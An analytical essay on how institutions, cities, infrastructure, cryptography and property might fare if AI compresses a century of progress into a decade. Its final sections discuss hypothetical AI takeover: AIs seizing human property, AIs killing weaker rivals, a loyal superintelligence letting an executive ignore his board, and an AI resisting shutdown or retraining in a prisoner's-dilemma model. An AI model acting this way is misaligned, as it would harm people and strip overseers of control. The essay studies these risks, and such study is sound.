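If everything sped up equally, including Kennedy's thinking, history would take the same course in less time. But people can't think ten times faster, and many institutions have fixed timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everybody is awake for only 100 minutes a day. One of their examples is the US Food and Drug Administration, which has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. In 2020 it met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company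 announced its trial results, possibly because of this rule. In a world moving ten times as fast, a one-month delay would matter as much as a ten-month delay does now.

### Two clocks

How dangerous such a decade would be for an institution depends on what might end that institution. Some risks grow with calendar time, regardless of how fast technology advances. Rulers die, harvests fail and elections bring an agency's opponents to power. Other risks come from new technology, as when power looms displaced hand-loom weavers and online video displaced video rental shops.

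A simple model gives each kind of risk its own clock. Let a be an institution's risk of ending per calendar year, and b its risk per year's worth of technological change at the past century's pace. Both work like the hazard rates of earlier sections. In a decade that contains a century of technological progress, the first clock advances 10 years and the second 100, so the chance of survival is

S = exp(−(10a + 100b))

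In an ordinary decade both clocks advance by 10 years, and the chance is exp(−(10a + 10b)). The table compares three imaginary institutions.

| a | b | Survives an ordinary decade | Survives a decade with a century of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

These are not estimates for any real institution, but the third column shows a general problem with using past lifespans. The three institutions look identical as long as technology advances at a steady pace, because we can then infer only the sum of a and b from the record. To estimate a and b separately, a researcher would have to compare similar institutions in periods of slow and fast technological change, and such periods usually differ in many other ways too.

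The model also treats b as fixed, but faster change may raise it. Britain's Parliament had decades to respond to the factory with inspectors and new company law. If reformers had no time to adapt and b doubled from 0.005 to 0.01, the chance of survival in the middle row would fall from 0.58 to 0.35. But AI might also help officials rewrite rules much faster than they can now. If that halved b, the chance would rise from 0.58 to 0.74.

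Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object that the second clock should count only technology that people have put to use. If inventors make a century of progress in the decade but people put only 30 years' worth to use, the institution in the middle row has a 0.82 chance of surviving.

### Capability and adoption in late 2026

So far, AI's abilities have grown faster than most people's use of them. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Progress in computer security has been even faster. In April, a model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in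 every completed run, although nobody was actively defending it.

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they use it every day. A year earlier, the figures were 45% and 10%.

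This is slow compared with the growth in what AI can do, but not compared with electrification. Electric motors took about 25 years from their first use in factories to reach a quarter of American factories' machine-driving capacity, while a quarter of businesses use AI only four years after ChatGPT came out. But this comparison overstates how fast AI has been adopted, because the factory figure measures how much of the machinery ran on electricity, whereas a business can count as a user of AI even if it does nearly all its work as before.

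Both sides can find support in these numbers. Most of the economy looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. But OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, which fits the AI Futures Project's prediction that AI companies would adopt AI fastest. We can't tell from either fact what would happen if these companies built a superintelligence.

An institution that is slow to adopt AI can still be harmed by other people's use of it. In their newsletter post *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limits on how fast organisations adopt AI will slow its effects on jobs, but they accept that attackers can cause harm without waiting for that adoption. A bank that has never bought an AI product, for example, could still lose its records to an attacker who uses one. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments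 to prepare by making society more resilient, which they think requires politicians to get better at ordinary policymaking.

### Expecting no change is also a forecast

The two-clock model assumes that a year's worth of progress from AI threatens institutions in the same way as a year's worth did before. Michael Dickens would reject that assumption. He argues in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* (2026) that AGI would replace people's judgment as well as their labour, so today's politics can't be projected forward at any speed.

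Dickens was writing for animal welfare campaigners, some of whom expect AGI to make cultivated meat (grown from animal cells) cheap and practical, but also expect the farm lobby to keep getting it banned. He thinks these expectations are inconsistent, because an AI system that could solve the technical problem could also do the work of lobbyists, campaigners and policy experts. He sees no reason why the political forces of 2026 should still matter then. He is equally doubtful that shareholders would keep their property rights, and refers readers to Jan Kulveit's criticism of economists who assume they would.

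One article Dickens criticises gave practical analysis as its reason for concentrating on existing institutions. Dickens replies that people who are very uncertain may reasonably decline to predict, but that "predicting that governments and institutions won't change is still a prediction!" If the aim is just ease of analysis, he suggests assuming that the first superintelligence will become a world government and follow its written constitution, which he considers unlikely but more likely than no change.

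Dickens is right that predicting no change is still a forecast. A plan that relies on today's regulator assumes the regulator will survive, so the planner should give that survival a probability. But Dickens goes too far in saying that nothing obvious would keep present politics in place. Pensioners would still vote to defend their pensions, and people would still follow many rules because they expect others to. AI could end the conditions that make this work, but anyone who predicts this has to show how in each case. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make the related complaint that writers about AGI treat it as a magical solvent for human institutions.

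One commenter, titotal, thinks Dickens assumes that every proposed technology will arrive soon after AGI. Someone in 1965 would have been surprised by a future with powerful computers in people's pockets but no human spaceflight beyond the moon. Another commenter, Hodz, suggested that AI might replace programmers but not investigative journalists or laboratory workers, which would make it transformative without being general. Dickens answered that programming and mathematics are the skills that speed up AI research, so AI would soon catch up at everything else. The strength of his answer depends on how quickly that would happen. AI systems already write most of the code at the leading AI companies, but they still fall short of a competent employee at much other work.

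A third reader, Hazo, pointed out that if people survive with roughly their current preferences, they may not want cultivated meat. The technology could then succeed and the law could disappear without much changing on farms.

James Özden made the more practical objection that if the world becomes extremely strange, campaigners' current work is unlikely to have predictable effects, so they may achieve most by planning for less strange futures. This is a sensible way to decide where to put effort, but it doesn't make those futures any more likely. Dickens largely agreed, and thinks it is reasonable to plan for a world without AGI or to leave AI out because it is too unpredictable. He objects only to people who predict a technological revolution and assume everything else will stay the same.

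### How "no change" has done before

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has tested the forecast of no change against several alternatives. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change or regions break away.

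The researchers chose slow-moving subjects, but left out countries such as Iceland where change was hardly conceivable. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change. They scored each forecast with the formula

score = (f − x)²

where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the change happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. These are the average scores for the 25-year forecasts.

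| Forecast | Nuclear status | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no change" | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Always the true frequency of change | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Predicting "no change" was right most of the time but had the worst score on both subjects. But over five years, it matched the specialists on nuclear weapons, with a score of 0.02. The forecasters' success over 25 years is impressive because the second row uses the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists on nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't. Specialists on borders did no better than other people.

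Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their study had few participants, who spent about a minute on each country. They attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

Forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk adds up. Most of those who gave a change at least a 10% chance of happening within five years gave it a lower chance over 10 and 25 years than a constant risk would imply. If a century of technological change happened in a decade, someone making the same mistake could badly underestimate the danger to an institution whose risks come mostly from technology.

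The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war within ten years. Specialists on nuclear weapons gave an average estimate of 5%, and the others gave 13%. The specialists scored better because no war happened. If one had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse than the others, at 0.85 against 0.73 (higher is worse). A forecaster's good record from a stable period is therefore useful evidence about a future in which AI spreads slowly, but much weaker evidence about one in which AI systems make the decisions.

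## Which physical structures and limits would remain?

Even if AI brought a century of technological progress in a decade, people would start that decade with the cities, roads and power stations they already had. Many such structures have outlasted their original purpose. Others would last only until people could build replacements quickly enough.

### Cities and roads

American bombing in the Second World War destroyed about half the built-up area of the typical targeted Japanese city. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) used the bombing to test whether a huge but temporary shock permanently changes the relative size of cities. They compared the growth of 303 cities after 1947 with the population each had lost through wartime destruction. A coefficient of 0 would mean that bombed cities never caught up, and −1 that they recovered completely. The estimate was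 −1.05 by 1960. Controlling for each city's prewar growth rate, it was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. The atomic bomb immediately killed about a fifth of Hiroshima's residents, but that city also returned to its prewar trend, a little later than the others.

Davis and Weinstein attribute the recovery mainly to geography, since harbours and plains survive a firestorm. In a second study, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, they found that cities typically recovered their share of manufacturing too. But survivors also still had homes to return to and expected the city to come back, so the recovery doesn't establish that geography was the cause. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* examines Hiroshima block by block. The ruined centre was the main hub again within five years, and the location's observed characteristics don't explain why. Shopkeepers and employers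 may have gone back because they expected everyone else to.

American river towns are a cleaner test, because their original advantage disappeared. Many began at the fall line, where rivers drop over rapids to the coastal plain. *Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) describes how tobacco growers above the falls of the James River sent their crop down in canoe-like boats, which had to unload where ocean-going ships could go no further upstream. Richmond, Virginia, grew up there. Canals and railways later made the unloading unnecessary. Between 1880 and 1930, the average fall-line county's share of the water-transport jobs on its river fell from 13.1% to 2.6%.

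Land within 15 miles of such a crossing is still much more built up than comparable land in the same river basin. Bleakley and Lin report a difference of 50% to 110%, but those figures are logarithms. Converted to percentages, they are about 65% to 200%, depending on whether we measure population or light at night. The difference probably persists because people want to live and work near other people, and the river trade happened to determine where they gathered. Old houses don't seem to be the reason, because they make up a smaller share of the housing in these places than in the rest of the sample.

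A town can also keep people in a location that has become a poor choice. Roman towns in Britain and France developed in similar ways until the fourth century. Britain's then collapsed, and none functioned between about 450 and 600, while many French ones survived. Michaels and Rauch (2018) found in *Resetting the Urban Network* that 16 of France's 20 largest cities today are near the site of a Roman town, compared with only two or three of Britain's, depending on the version of the paper.

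The Romans placed their towns along roads, whereas medieval merchants needed water transport. In Britain, where people could choose town sites again, medieval towns were about two and a half times as likely as Roman ones to have access to the sea or a navigable river. In France, the share of towns with such access hardly changed. Michaels and Rauch estimated in a 2014 draft that France's larger towns would have had 23% to 29% more people in 1800 if all of them had had this access. That may overstate the loss to the country, since some of those extra people would have come from other French towns.

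Roman roads seem to have had less lasting influence where people stopped needing them. Between the fourth and sixth centuries, people in the Middle East and North Africa gave up wheeled vehicles for camels. Prices in a Roman edict of 301 suggest that moving goods by ox had cost about 20% more than by camel. Dalgaard, Kaarsen and colleagues (2021), in *Roman Roads to Prosperity*, divided the former empire into 693 areas and measured how much of each lay within five kilometres of a major Roman road. In Europe, each extra percentage point of land near a Roman road goes with about 0.2 points more land near a modern road. In the Middle East and North Africa, the estimate is slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. The gap between the two estimates is nearly three times its standard error, so it is probably real, though neighbouring areas are not independent of each other, as in other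 persistence studies. In the year 500, places with more Roman roads had more towns in both regions, so the difference arose later.

Most large cities would probably survive the loss of the work that now brings people to them, provided that people still want to live near one another and can pay for water, power and repairs. If residents lost their incomes and governments stopped functioning, cities would be more likely to empty, as most towns in Roman Britain did after Roman rule ended, than to recover as Hiroshima did after the atomic bombing.

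### Power stations and machines

Equipment wears out, so how long it stays in use depends on when owners replace it. Suppose that every power station lasts 40 years and that their ages are evenly spread, so that one in 40 closes each year. If builders use only a new technology from now on, and total capacity grows at a yearly rate g, the old technology's share after t years is

share = (1 − t/40) / (1 + g)^t

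| Yearly growth in capacity | Old share after 10 years | Old share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 50% |
| 2% | 62% | 34% |
| 10% | 29% | 7% |
| 100% | under 0.1% | almost nothing |

In every row, three-quarters of the old stations are still running after ten years, but with fast growth they become a small part of a much larger system.

Dan Tong and colleagues' "Committed Emissions from Existing Energy Infrastructure" (2019) estimates future carbon dioxide emissions from the world's existing power stations, industrial plants, vehicles and buildings. If owners kept this equipment for typical lifetimes and used it as they had in the past, it would emit about 658 billion tonnes. That was more than the 420 to 580 billion tonnes that people could still emit with a reasonable chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. But the estimates ranged from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on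 assumptions about how long and how hard owners would run the equipment.

An owner has a reason to scrap a working power station only if building and running a new one costs less than running the old one. Suppose the old station's fuel and upkeep cost $30 per megawatt-hour, and power from a new station of the same type costs $70, including construction. A better design with a total cost of $50 would win every order for a new station, but no owner would scrap an old one for it. Owners of steam-driven factories were in much the same position when electric motors arrived. If AI cut the cost of the new design to $25, every owner would want to replace their old station immediately, and the speed of change would depend on how fast builders could work.

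New equipment may also add to the old without replacing it. The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues in *More and More and More* (2024) that new energy sources have mostly added to older ones, often while increasing demand for older materials. In the early twentieth century, for instance, British coal mines used more wood for tunnel props than the country had burned in the mid-eighteenth century. The world burned more coal in 2024 than in any earlier year. Fressoz is right about world totals, but new technologies can still replace old ones in individual countries. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960. If AI greatly increases the demand for electricity, old power stations could stay open longer than their owners had planned.

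### AI's own bottlenecks

AI companies also depend on grid connections and electrical equipment that take years to get. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from the request for a grid connection to completion, compared with less than two years for projects completed in 2008. Large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and their users, took about 128 weeks to be delivered as of mid-2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

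China has abundant energy but is short of AI chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, the country's biggest developer of AI chips. The site is one of China's largest AI data centres but has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has also shelved the sale of its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home.

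Building the site has been quick by most standards. Workers demolished villages to clear the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a building takes about two years on average to go from the start of work on its shell to running at full capacity.

When one shortage eases, another can take its place. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need close to their processors. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Part of this constraint is legal. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think American export controls make it unlikely that Huawei will catch up by 2030. A change of policy could remove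 that obstacle much faster than engineers could work around it.

Despite these bottlenecks, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If total capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, today's chips would make up only 3% of it in three years, even if none were retired.

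### Robots and weak links

Forethought, the research organisation behind the idea of a century in a decade, thinks AI could also speed up building. In "The Industrial Explosion" (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar suggest that AI systems would first direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such an economy could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things can.

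If robot-run industry began with a thousandth of the world's industrial capacity and doubled every year, it would need about ten years to match the rest. During most of that time, people would still depend largely on the factories and power lines they have now.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones gives a reason to expect even slower change in "A.I. and Our Economic Future" (2026). He compares the tasks in an economy to the links of a chain, in which the weakest one limits the strength of the whole. In a simple version of this model, AI makes some tasks a times as productive. These tasks account for a share s of costs, and people can't easily use more of one task to make up for less of another. Output then rises to

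1 / (s/a + 1 − s)

times its original level. If AI makes half of all tasks ten times as productive, output rises by only 82%. Even if it makes them infinitely productive, output merely doubles, because the other half takes as much work as before. With 90% of tasks, the limit is a tenfold increase.

In this formula, the ceiling disappears when s reaches 1, and Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to raise s to 1. So the disagreement is mostly about whether some necessary task would stay slow. Plausible candidates are getting permission to build and opening a copper mine, which often takes more than a decade. But people can sometimes avoid a weak link, for instance by using aluminium instead of copper in power lines. Jones's argument is strong for the first years of a transition, but much weaker as a reason to think that a particular shortage, such as today's shortage of transformers, will still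 matter in 2040.

### Proved limits and presumed ones

Even in a fully automated economy, no signal would travel faster than light, which takes about 19 milliseconds to go from London to New York and between 3 and 22 minutes to go from Earth to Mars. An AI system on Earth, however intelligent, could not steer a vehicle on Mars in real time. This limit has passed more than a century of tests, though physicists can't prove it the way mathematicians prove a theorem.

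Another limit concerns the energy cost of computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists in France came close to this minimum in 2012 by slowly erasing a bit stored in the position of a tiny glass bead.

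Today's computers use far more energy than Landauer's bound requires. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger site uses 170 megawatts and can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ eight-bit operations a second. That is about 10⁻¹² joules per operation, or some 370 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Each operation erases many bits, so the true gap is smaller but still enormous. The bound also applies only to erasure, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle avoid erasing anything. Landauer's bound will almost certainly still hold in 2050, but we can infer very little from it about what computing will cost then.

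Waste heat could restrict a robot economy sooner. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. If that doubled six times, the heat would warm the planet about as strongly as the greenhouse gases people have added so far. Solar power would avoid much of this, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway.

Cryptography mostly relies on limits that nobody has proved. One exception is the one-time pad, a random key as long as the message. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that no amount of computing can break it if the key stays secret and nobody uses it twice. Such keys are too cumbersome for most purposes, so people use methods such as RSA, which is secure only if it is hard to find the two prime numbers that someone multiplied to make a key. Mathematicians haven't found a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer, but they haven't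 proved that no such way exists.

From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored was 829 bits long. That record was then broken twice in 16 days. PostQuantum.com's "RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260" (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's Devin agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents made a known method cheaper to use by adapting existing open-source software to graphics chips and running it on idle machines. By the standard formula for that method's running time, factoring a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, and Weis considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with large data centres. A 2,048-bit key, a common size today, would take tens of billions of times as much work as the 896-bit one.

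The presumption was wrong for HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's "Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude" (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, makes the attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had put it to use.

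RSA users can respond to cheaper computing by choosing longer keys, but they can't work out how long a key must be to resist a method that nobody has thought of yet. Until recently, the best evidence that no such method was within reach was that human experts had tried for years and failed to find one. After HAWK, that evidence is weaker.

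## Would property, contracts and companies survive?

Property, contracts and companies consist of rules that people follow and courts enforce, so they could disappear if people and courts stopped doing so. If nobody recognised a data centre owner's title, for example, the building would still stand, but the owner could no longer charge anyone for using it. Many forecasts about who will be rich after AGI nevertheless take it for granted that these institutions will survive.

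### If ownership still counts

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel ask what would happen to inequality if machines could do all work and people kept what they own. They start with the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth becomes ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. Extra tools add little without extra people to use them, so as the rich accumulated capital, each unit of it earned less and wages rose. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht notes that most estimates support this, since firms can't easily replace workers with machines. But robots that needed no workers would stay useful however many there were, and nearly all income would go to their owners.

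Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably above 0.9 for shares. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think that if nearly all income came from investments, the income figure could settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Differences in saving would push it higher. If two people start with equal wealth and both earn 20% a year, but one reinvests 90% of the return and the other 60%, after 50 years the first is almost 14 times as rich as the second.

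Trammell and Patel therefore favour a steep tax on capital, coordinated between countries. Their analysis applies only if ownership still counts, and Patel has said that they took no position on whether it will.

### Whose power backs a title?

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected in February 2026 that economists treat secure property as a starting point when it is a result. In practice, a property right is often an entry in a database run by a state or a company. The entry matters only if some authority can notice violations and has the will and the force to act on them. Assuming stable property therefore means assuming a good deal about government.

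Kulveit also warns that an analysis relying on many such assumptions is unlikely to be right. If it needs ten of them and each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. That is too pessimistic for property, because the assumptions tend to be true or false together. If governments still function, courts and land registries probably do too. But he is right that a forecast about wealth should include a forecast about who will enforce property rights.

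Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, lists other assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that people remain the main owners of capital and can still invest sensibly when AI systems far outthink them. If those assumptions fail, property law could survive while people lose most of their share of wealth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people own 90% of all capital and AI systems own the rest, and that people's capital grows by 20% a year while AI systems' capital grows by 30%. People would own 14% after 50 years and about 0.3% after 100 years, without anyone breaking a law. They would still be about 9,100 times richer after 50 years than at the start, so they would be worse off only relative to AI systems. The forum post *On Owning Galaxies* describes a worse possibility, in which a superintelligence persuades people to sign everything away in legally binding agreements.

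The post mainly argues against the belief that shares in OpenAI will one day buy galaxies. It asks whether a chief executive with a superintelligence loyal only to him would step down because the board could legally dismiss him. The first reply, apparently by the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agrees that nobody will own anything if AI turns against people. But Alexander thinks AI might instead follow its spec, the document setting out how its developer wants it to behave. He expects specs to keep requiring models to serve users, obey national law and defer to some sort of corporate board. Politicians and company heads, most of whom have a stake in the present order, would ask these systems for advice, and money could keep its value partly because nobody had time to replace it.

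Other readers doubted that a chief executive would accept such limits. Alexander answered that the head of OpenAI would have to replace his alignment team with loyal and extremely competent people, who would then have to alter every important model over several months without anyone blowing the whistle. This is a better reply to the worry about one man acting alone than to another reader's suggestion that a whole company might turn its AI against everyone else. A third reader pointed out that in the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee seems to replace the shareholders as the ruling class. Alexander replied that wealth still exists in that ending, which is true, but small investors might still lose theirs. Shareholders' votes can influence a model only through directors, managers and the engineers who train it. Even if humans stay in charge, shareholders would keep their wealth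 only if the few who control the AI let them.

### Would AIs fear the precedent?

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AI systems might respect human property even if people could no longer force them to. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He proposes that AIs with lasting goals of their own should have the right to earn wages, make contracts and own property. An AI with savings would need other AIs to respect its ownership of them. If AIs took everything from people, each would wonder whether it was next, and all would have less reason to work and invest. AIs would therefore have a selfish reason to respect human property, even if they didn't care about people.

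Assadi compares people in this situation to Alaskans, who own property worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would easily win a war over it. He thinks they don't mainly because doing so would destroy everyone else's confidence in property.

The argument is easier to test with numbers. Suppose ten AIs own 8 units each and people own the remaining 20. If the AIs seize those 20 and share them equally, each has 10. But the seizure might also start a struggle in which any particular AI loses everything with probability p. On average, seizure pays if

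(1 − p) × 10 > 8

which is true when p is below 0.2. In general, the threshold equals the share of all property that people own. If AIs grew so rich that people owned only 1%, seizure would pay only when p was below 0.01, so people might be safer as small owners than as large ones. Lost output lowers the threshold too. If the upheaval destroyed a tenth of everything, each AI would end up with 9 units, and p would have to be below about 0.11.

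Everything then depends on p. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan suggested to Assadi that AIs could take property from owners who contribute nothing and leave the productive ones alone. Assadi answered that any AI can expect better models to make it obsolete one day, and it would then be living off its savings, as people were. Even an AI that expected to remain the best might worry that weaker AIs would refuse to work for the same wages. Filan thought the strongest AIs might prefer to kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on their computers. Assadi replied that the weaker ones could destroy those computers first, and that small, cheap models might always be best for simple jobs.

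Assadi acknowledges that the argument fails if a single AI becomes so capable that it needs nobody else, because it would have no one to fear. He sees a 5% to 10% chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. He thinks this is unlikely because progress so far has depended on more chips and data, which couldn't increase fast enough. He wrote this around the start of 2026, before METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, so his figure may be too low.

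The argument also fails if AIs coordinate so well that they don't need property rules to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi doubts they will, since even perfectly rational parties can hide information or later break a promise. He adds that Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't seize his ice cream. But the seller can call on police and courts that Amazon doesn't control, so we can't infer much from this example about a world in which the stronger party also runs the courts.

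A rule that excludes only humans is the most serious threat to Assadi's argument. His answer about obsolescence gives AIs a reason not to take property from owners for being useless, since any AI could become useless, but no reason not to take it from owners for being human, since no AI needs to fear becoming human. Assadi expects rival groups to contain both people and AIs, and he thinks that denying AIs rights is what would unite AIs against people. Mowshowitz thinks AIs would probably agree to exclude only humans eventually. Filan pointed out that people kill pigs without worrying about the example this sets for AIs. Assadi replied that pigs can't take part in a system of mutual restraint, and that AIs will know stronger AIs are coming, while most people have never thought about that.

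One AI could also break a rule that nearly all the others want to keep. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of taking some human property, and that once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one takes property is 39%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning but thought AIs might police one another. He puts the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5% to 10% if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

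### Testing the argument on history

Assadi's main evidence that expropriation is ruinous is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned farm produce and banned private trade. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. A civil war accounts for some of this, but Lenin's retreat from the policy suggests he also thought it had failed. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the Bolsheviks took grain from the peasants who grew it, while people in Assadi's future might produce nothing, so taking their property would not reduce their output.

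Landlords who live on rent are a closer match. After the Second World War, the Japanese government, under American occupation, forced absentee landlords to sell their land at prices that inflation soon made almost worthless. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from nearly half to about a tenth. Investors elsewhere in the economy did not conclude that they would be forced to sell next, and decades of fast growth followed.

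Rulers have also taken property from one group while making everyone else's more secure. In July 1290 Edward I expelled England's Jews and took their houses and the debts owed to them. That same month he enacted Quia Emptores, a statute still in force, which let free tenants sell their land without their lord's consent. English landowners evidently did not expect to lose their property as the Jews had.

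Assadi is right that conquerors seldom take everything. Some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Spanish made the Aztec royal family nobles. According to a story Assadi tells, the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their fields into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, suggested taxing them instead. But these people kept their property or their lives because they were useful to the conquerors as local rulers or taxpayers, whereas Assadi's argument is supposed to work even when people are of no use to AIs.

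Assadi compares two American policies in the dispossession of Native Americans. Thomas Jefferson wanted tribes to adopt modern farming, which needed less land, and to give up the rest of their land in partly forced sales. The Cherokee did adopt modern farming, but Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with them and pushed to remove them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi considers this unjust and also irrational, because other tribes learned not to trust American offers and the later wars became more costly.

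He may be right about the wars, but the Cherokee case still counts against him. He says that expropriation often happens between groups with no common legal system. Yet the Cherokee had treaties with the United States, a written constitution and, in 1832, a Supreme Court ruling in their favour. Georgia distributed their land to white settlers by lottery, and the winners farmed and sold it like any other property. Taking the Cherokee's land did not undermine the settlers' confidence in their own titles, as Assadi's argument would predict.

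Assadi accepts that Tasmania is the closest historical match to the usual fear about AI. British colonists there killed much of the Aboriginal population in the early nineteenth century and removed most of the survivors to a smaller island. He attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of any shared system of property, and concludes that AIs should join the human system gradually, before they are much more powerful. This advice is reasonable, but the Cherokee case suggests it might not be enough.

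### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want AIs to have similar rights for a different reason. They start from today's law, under which AI systems belong to the companies that make them. A company has a strong reason to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals it doesn't share, and an AI that can plan ahead has a strong reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. These invented payoffs illustrate the dilemma, with the humans' payoff first.

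| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by fighting back and 0 otherwise. Suppose the two sides can make enforceable contracts, and years of trade would add 10 to what each gets from mutual peace. Peace is then worth 13 to each side, far more than a successful attack. Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because attacking is still the best response to an attack. But humans should now keep the peace if they think there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the AI will do the same.

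Salib and Goldstein argue that a simple treaty between humans and AIs wouldn't work, because if one side destroyed the other, nobody would be left to sue. They also doubt that AIs would believe a promise never to switch them off, since people might break it as AI improved. But small exchanges, such as computing power for a new medicine, benefit both sides and don't require either to trust the other with its survival. An AI that owned property would also have something to lose, so courts could punish it for fraud or violence.

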